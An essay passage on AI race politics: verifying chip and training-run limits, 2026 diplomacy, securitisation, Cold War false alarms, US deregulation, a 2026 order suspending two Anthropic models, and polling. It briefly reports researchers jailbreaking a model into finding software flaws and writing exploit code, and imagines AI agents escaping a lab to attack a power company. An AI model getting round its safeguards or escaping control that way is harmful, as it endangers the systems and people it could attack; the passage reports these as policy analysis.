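In the game that the previous section worked through, each builder prefers to be careful if it is confident enough that its rival will be too. Inspections could supply that confidence. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are often inaccurate. An agreement would therefore probably have to limit the equipment and activities that go into AI, and some of these are much easier to check than others:

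| What inspectors want to know | How they could find out | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips a country has | Records from the few factories that make them | Smuggled chips and old stocks |
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite pictures, electricity use, visits | Many small sites linked together |
| What a training run produced | Repeating parts of the run | Runs on chips nobody declared |
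| What researchers have discovered | Interviews, whistleblowers, spies | Most good ideas |
| Whether a country has deleted a model | No reliable method | A copy on a portable drive |

Inspectors can check a training run without watching every minute of it. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors could later pick stretches of the run at random, repeat the calculations and check that the snapshots matched. If a developer had falsified one stretch in a hundred, repeating 100 stretches would give inspectors a 63 per cent chance of catching it, and repeating 300 would give them a 95 per cent chance. Because the record would contain the developer's code and data, both governments would need to trust the computers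 the inspectors used.

The method works only for chips that inspectors know about, so a cheat would use secret ones. An agreement can tolerate some cheating if inspectors find it before it gives anyone a dangerous advantage. In the earlier example, about 8,000 chips needed a year for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A country that had hidden 4,000 of them would need two years, so inspectors would have plenty of time to find them. But if better algorithms cut the computation needed to train the same model to a tenth, the hidden chips would finish in about ten weeks. Inspections would have to become more frequent every year, or the limit on undeclared chips would have to be much lower. An agreement based on chips can therefore probably gain years but can't last forever.

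Embedded evaluators could detect some of what chip counts miss, since they would hear about discoveries and see how a company uses its computers. Amodei considers them the key step for verifying any promise to pace development. But a report from American evaluators would reassure Beijing only if it trusted them. Both governments would find it hard to let the other's inspectors into their best laboratories, although the United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted inspections at missile sites.

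Rendall and colleagues list bolder proposals, such as an international agency to regulate superintelligence or a single international project with a monopoly on advanced research. They expect some of the same obstacles that defeated the American plans of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which had a similar aim. They are more hopeful about cooperation on safety research, which needs far less trust. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. Sharing that research would make a race less dangerous, whether or not it slowed anyone down.

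### What governments have promised

Diplomacy on AI moved quickly in the autumn of 2026, but it has produced few obligations:

| Event | What came out of it | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Trump and Xi, September | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | Talk to each other, with no limit on either side's AI |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Signatories set no deadlines and no common limits on risk |
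| Trump and Xi, November | Agreement that some "joint guardrails" are needed | Nothing specific, since Trump gave no details |
| Guterres's appeal, 23 November | A call for a global framework within a year, with independent oversight | Nothing, because it is a request |

The two presidents met in Shenzhen in November. China's account of the talks said that the countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included this. Even a firm promise of that kind would affect how armies use AI but leave companies free to develop it as fast as they liked.

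Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An agreement to slow down would not reassure either of the two leading countries about the other if neither had joined it.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, addressed his appeal to every country. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* also argues for working through the United Nations, on the grounds that risks on the scale Amodei describes are too large for a coalition of democracies to govern alone. It proposes a General Assembly process on verification and a body that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The body would include China and the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks. But it would have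 trouble enforcing its decisions against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because both have a veto in the Security Council.

The incident channel is the most useful of these measures so far, though Amodei mentions it only in a footnote. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to decide within hours whether it was under attack. A call from Washington might not convince it otherwise, but without a call it would have only the evidence of the break-in, which could look exactly like a deliberate attack.

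## What urgency does to policy

A government whose power grid is under attack has hours to respond, and few people would expect it to hold public hearings first. People who see AI as a now-or-never problem start to treat years of ordinary policy as the same kind of emergency.

Suppose a parliamentary committee wants three months to study a bill on AI. If parliament can amend the law later, the study only sets the law back by three months. But if a rival may win before parliament gets another chance, or somebody may build a system that nobody can control, those three months could be disastrous. The study then looks like delay, even though it is just as useful.

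Legislators who believe in such a deadline also can't try a rule in one region first or wait to see how it works abroad. Authority tends to move to presidents, ministers and security agencies, because they can issue orders quickly. Anyone who asks for evidence may seem to be helping the enemy. Samm Sacks told Transformer about an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

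### Securitisation

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. Somebody has to name the threat and what it endangers, and an audience has to agree. The speaker can then break normal rules, for instance by keeping a programme secret or spending money without a vote.

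The theory describes how people come to treat something as a security matter, whether or not the threat is real. A mayor who orders people out of their homes before a flood is securitising the flood, and may save their lives. But Buzan and colleagues generally preferred to deal with problems through normal politics, where opponents can question the facts and voters can reverse a mistake.

Both camps in the AI debate treat AI as a security emergency. President Trump presents China's progress as the danger and wants to remove rules. MIRI presents superintelligence as the danger and wants governments to stop everyone from building it. Advocates of a ban mostly ask for laws and treaties, which legislatures would debate, but enforcing a ban could also require exceptional powers, such as monitoring researchers.

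Lawmakers can also reject appeals to urgency. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, arguing in part that a patchwork of state laws would help China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal.

### The German bomb, the missile gap and British radar

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl describe two American weapons programmes that show how a country can race against an opponent that isn't competing (*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022).

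In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Most of the scientists who pressed for an American bomb feared a Nazi monopoly. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials elsewhere. The Americans didn't know this, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project was using 0.4 per cent of American GDP.

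In November 1944, Allied troops took Strasbourg, where an American intelligence team found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project within weeks, but hardly anybody followed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan that August. The war with Japan had given the government a new reason to finish the bomb, and many people still think it was a good one. But most of the scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb, and no rule required anyone to review the project when that reason disappeared.

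The second programme began after 1957, when the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile and launched the Sputnik satellite. Many American experts became convinced that the Soviets were far ahead in missiles, and John F. Kennedy came to office promising to close this "missile gap", as the Institute for Global Affairs' *Don't Mind the Missile Gap* (2024) recounts. Army and Navy analysts doubted the gap existed, but officials sidelined them.

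The missile gap was in America's favour. Daniel Ellsberg, who advised the government on nuclear planning, later wrote that a 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet arsenal at four intercontinental missiles, against about 40 American ones. The declassified estimate from that September gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, which would still have left the United States ahead. American leaders continued their buildup anyway, and by 1967 they had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the rush hastened today's situation, in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

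These cases can't show how often alarms are false, since Belfield and Ruhl chose them as examples of mistakes. They still think American scientists were "surely right" to push for a bomb, given what the scientists knew in 1942. A government that waits for proof that its enemy is racing may get it too late.

British radar is a case where urgency was right. On 26 February 1935, Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins showed that radio waves could detect a bomber in flight. Germany revealed its new air force within weeks. Britain had about 20 radar stations working when war began in September 1939, and they guided its fighters in the Battle of Britain the following summer. If the government had waited until Germany attacked, it would have had no time to build the stations.

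Even so, the official in charge of research, Hugh Dowding, had asked for a demonstration before he would pay for development. Building radar was also fairly safe, because if Germany had never attacked, Britain would only have wasted some money on masts. The Americans' mistakes about Germany and the Soviet Union helped to produce weapons that still threaten everyone. A false alarm therefore does much more harm if the response is to build something dangerous, and a superintelligence that nobody knows how to align would be more dangerous than a missile.

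The mistake may also be harder to discover with AI, because satellites can't photograph algorithms the way American ones could photograph Soviet missile sites from August 1960. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can easily fake progress in AI, and that its rivals may then spend heavily to match something that doesn't exist.

### Fewer rules, in order to win

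The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, uses the race to argue against regulation. *Noteworthy* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reproduces long passages of the plan with CNAS researchers' comments. In these passages, the administration tells agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, began under President Biden. The plan also tells agencies that fund AI projects to consider how strictly a state regulates AI before giving it money. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw this as a way to get much of what Congress had just refused.

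The administration compares AI with the space race, which America won. The space race is an odd precedent for the idea that second place would be fatal, because the Soviet Union remained a superpower for two decades after losing the race to the Moon.

Trump went further on 11 December 2025 with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He wrote that to win, American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of the most "onerous" laws, and states with laws on the list would lose some federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed.

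Some of Trump's reasons were unrelated to the race. Fifty sets of rules are a burden, especially for a small company, and a single national standard could be better. He also told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety or on how states use AI themselves. But because of the race, he moved against other state laws without waiting for Congress to write the national standard. If the lawsuits against those laws succeed and Congress never writes the standard, companies will have to follow neither.

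The order has had less effect than Trump wanted. A president can sue a state or withhold some of its federal money, but only Congress and the courts can override state laws. Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI.

In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a more limited override of state laws in the House. It would last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group quoted in the article complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI.

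Export controls are the main restriction that fits the administration's story, because they are meant to slow China without slowing American companies. The Action Plan calls for using location-tracking features on advanced chips and controlling the sale of more parts for chip-making machines. It also calls for selling complete packages of American AI to friendly countries. CNAS's Geoff Gertz noted that allies were already confused about the strategy because the administration had reversed its policy on selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China. "We must win" can justify either withholding a chip to hold China back or selling it to keep China dependent, so politicians need another argument to choose between them.

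### The order of 12 June 2026

Six months after Trump's order against state regulation, his administration suddenly imposed a restriction of its own. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted cybersecurity partners. At 5.21 that Friday afternoon, it received a letter from the government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

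The government's order didn't bar Americans from using Anthropic's two strongest models, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone worldwide. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order "unprecedented" and reported that an American official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

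The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws in the company's tests, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If the tests were sound, foreign hackers could have found these flaws without Fable 5.

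Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing the danger down. But more than 100 executives from technology and cybersecurity companies also asked the government to lift the ban. The ban was meant to keep a tool from attackers, but it also took the tool from the people repairing the systems they might attack. The executives wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

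The government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies on 26 June, and it lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often.

A government that hears of a dangerous flaw can reasonably act before it has all the facts, because attackers could exploit the flaw while hearings were held. The order's weakness was that it gave Anthropic no specific account of the danger. The company said it had received only verbal evidence, so at first neither it nor the public could judge whether the response was proportionate. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

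The government also had influence over companies it hadn't formally restricted. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that officials asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. After the dispute, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to some future models and their safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and that investors would worry about a government that could turn off its models at will. A company in that position may accept conditions that the law doesn't require.

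Urgency can lead to more regulation or less. The December order was meant to remove rules, and the June order imposed one. In both cases, officials acted without a new law and left others to argue about it afterwards.

Congress may now write some of this into law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Anyone who wants the first two provisions would have to accept the third unless negotiators separate them.

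### Predictions from 2018

Scholars were warning about talk of an AI race years before these orders. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the dangers of describing AI development as a race, as well as those of an actual race. They thought these dangers could include cutting corners on safety and governance, and a higher risk of conflict. They also looked for other descriptions that would encourage cooperation.

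Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's concern about governance has the best support. Trump cited the AI race as a reason to challenge state laws before a national standard had replaced them. The record on safety is mixed. Anthropic cited its competitors when it dropped its promise to pause, but OpenAI withheld a more capable model during the competition. The United States and China haven't fought over AI, although American strategists have proposed that each country threaten the other's data centres. The two governments have also opened a dialogue, the sort of cooperation Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped for.

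It is hard to tell how much of this the story caused. Companies would compete for customers even if no politician had mentioned a race, and Republicans opposed many regulations before they worried about AI. Trump's order is the clearest case because he gave his reasons in writing, though he might have issued it for his other reasons alone.

More recent critics focus on how the arms-race narrative affects political choices. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argues that the narrative misunderstands the risks of AI and creates new ones. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a set of essays from Cambridge University whose contributors fear that the narrative narrows the choices politicians think they have.

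### What voters make of it

American voters care about leading in AI, but not unconditionally. In July 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* reported that 43 per cent of Americans considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, which used a scale from 0 to 10, concluded that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a race. Men and older people considered leadership more important.

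People answer differently when a question mentions a tradeoff. According to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter rules even if these might give China the lead. Republicans supported regulation less than Democrats and independents did. These results are compatible with Pew's because a person can consider the lead very important and safety even more important.

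Pew also found that three times as many Americans said China was ahead in AI as said the United States was, though many weren't sure. But the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. Voters may be imagining a Chinese lead, as Americans imagined a Soviet lead in missiles during the Cold War, and that would make it easier for a politician to promise to close the gap.

None of these polls shows whether hearing about a race changes anyone's mind, because people who already dislike regulation may also be the ones who find the race convincing. An experiment can test whether it does, and GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes one in which researchers randomly assigned Americans to consider different arguments about an AI arms race with China. They concluded that anyone who wants to communicate the dangers of such a race must also explain the policy trade-offs.

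That experiment was about the arms race in general. To learn how race messages affect support for regulation, researchers could show one group a politician's warning that China is about to win and another group a neutral text about AI, then ask both whether companies should have to spend three months testing each new model. To use invented figures, if 60 per cent of those who read the neutral text said yes but only 50 per cent of those who read the warning did, the warning would have reduced support by 10 percentage points. To test whether information weakens the effect, researchers could show a third group the same warning along with an estimate of how far behind China is.

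### How much risk a delay is worth

Politicians who say that America must not slow down are making a claim about probabilities, though they seldom give any. Suppose that a leading country has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it builds powerful AI now, and an 8 per cent chance if it first spends another year on safety work. During that year, a less careful rival might take the lead, and the rival's AI would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

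If *q* is the chance that the delay lets the rival lead, the total risk after a delay is 8(1 − *q*) + 20*q* per cent, or 8 + 12*q*. This is less than 10 per cent when *q* is below one sixth, or about 17 per cent. If the country thinks the rival has a 10 per cent chance of overtaking it, it should wait, because the total risk is 9.2 per cent. At 30 per cent it should go ahead, because waiting would raise the total to 11.6 per cent.

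The answer depends heavily on how careless the rival is and how much good the extra year does. The table gives the highest chance of losing the lead at which the delay is still the safer choice:

| The delay cuts the leader's risk from 10% to | Rival's risk is 12% | Rival's risk is 20% | Rival's risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 33% | 9% | 2% |
| 8% | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 5% | 71% | 33% | 11% |

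These figures are invented, but they show what people on each side have to believe. Someone who rejects any delay must think that the rival is very reckless, that a year of safety work achieves little, or that the lead is very likely to be lost. If the rival is no more dangerous than the leader would be without the delay, waiting can't raise the risk.

The calculation assumes that the country is certain to lead if it doesn't wait. Suppose instead that the rival has a 10 per cent chance of winning even if the country doesn't wait. Going ahead then carries an 11 per cent risk, and delay is safer as long as it leaves the rival with less than a 25 per cent chance of winning. Only the risk that delay adds counts against delaying.

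Many people would also mind a rival's victory that caused no disaster. If the country considers such a victory a tenth as bad as a disaster, the expected harm when the rival leads rises from 20 to 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 28, and the threshold falls from 17 per cent to 10 per cent. Aschenbrenner, who fears a permanent dictatorship, would put the harm much higher and the threshold lower.

The length of the lead matters most. If a country with a lead of a few months stopped alone for a year, its *q* would be far above 17 per cent. If it stopped for three months instead, and that achieved only a quarter as much, the risk would fall from 10 to 9.5 per cent and the threshold would be just under 5 per cent. With a two-year lead, it could stop for the full year fairly safely. Chip controls can lower *q*, and an agreement to slow down together could bring it close to zero.

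Delay might have other drawbacks. In a chapter of the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how close anyone is and governments may miscalculate. She therefore thinks faster development could make the world more stable. The missile gap supports her point about uncertainty. But governments can also reduce uncertainty by learning more about each other, as America did with its satellites, without building anything dangerous sooner.

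### Measures for every camp

Some measures would be worth taking whoever is right about the race:

| Measure | Why someone who wants to win would support it | Why someone who wants a halt would support it | Why someone who expects slow change would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better security at AI companies | Rivals can't steal the lead | Fewer untraceable copies of dangerous models | Criminals have more trouble getting in |
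| Government testing of leading models | Shows early what rivals will soon be able to do | May reveal when a model is becoming too dangerous | Gives evidence of actual abilities |
| Plans for responding to AI incidents | An accident could turn the public against AI | Officials practise stopping a system | Hospitals and power companies recover faster |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Protects the country from attack | Closes one route to mass killing | Works whether or not the attacker used AI |
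| Better intelligence on foreign AI | Shows how long the lead is | Helps inspectors to catch cheats | Exposes imaginary gaps |

The Trump administration already supports much of this. Its Action Plan proposes that a Commerce Department centre evaluate leading models for national-security risks, that incident-response teams prepare for AI failures, and that federally funded scientists buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. Narayanan and Kapoor also want such screening.

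CNAS researchers liked these proposals but thought some were too weak. Morgan Peirce wanted the government and companies to rehearse responses to a cyberattack together, instead of mostly sharing information. Janet Egan argued that people who want to win should care about accidents, because a couple of major ones had undone decades of progress in nuclear energy.

Emergency powers also need rules that every camp could accept. A law could let officials suspend a model at once, but require them to give the company their evidence within a few days. The suspension would end after two weeks unless an independent panel renewed it. People who want to win would have some protection against arbitrary orders. Advocates of a halt would get a power that courts are less likely to strike down, and critics of concentrated power would get limits on its use. Crash programmes could also require renewed approval.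 If the Manhattan Project had needed it whenever its main justification changed, the government would have had to make the case for continuing after Strasbourg.

None of these measures would satisfy MIRI, because a well-guarded laboratory with an excellent incident plan could still build a superintelligence that nobody can control. People who want to win the race would object as soon as testing took long enough to threaten the lead. Knowing how long the lead is would help settle that argument, but Chilukuri says the United States has no permanent way of finding out. Its intelligence agencies study foreign technology and its Commerce Department studies American technology, but they rarely combine their findings.
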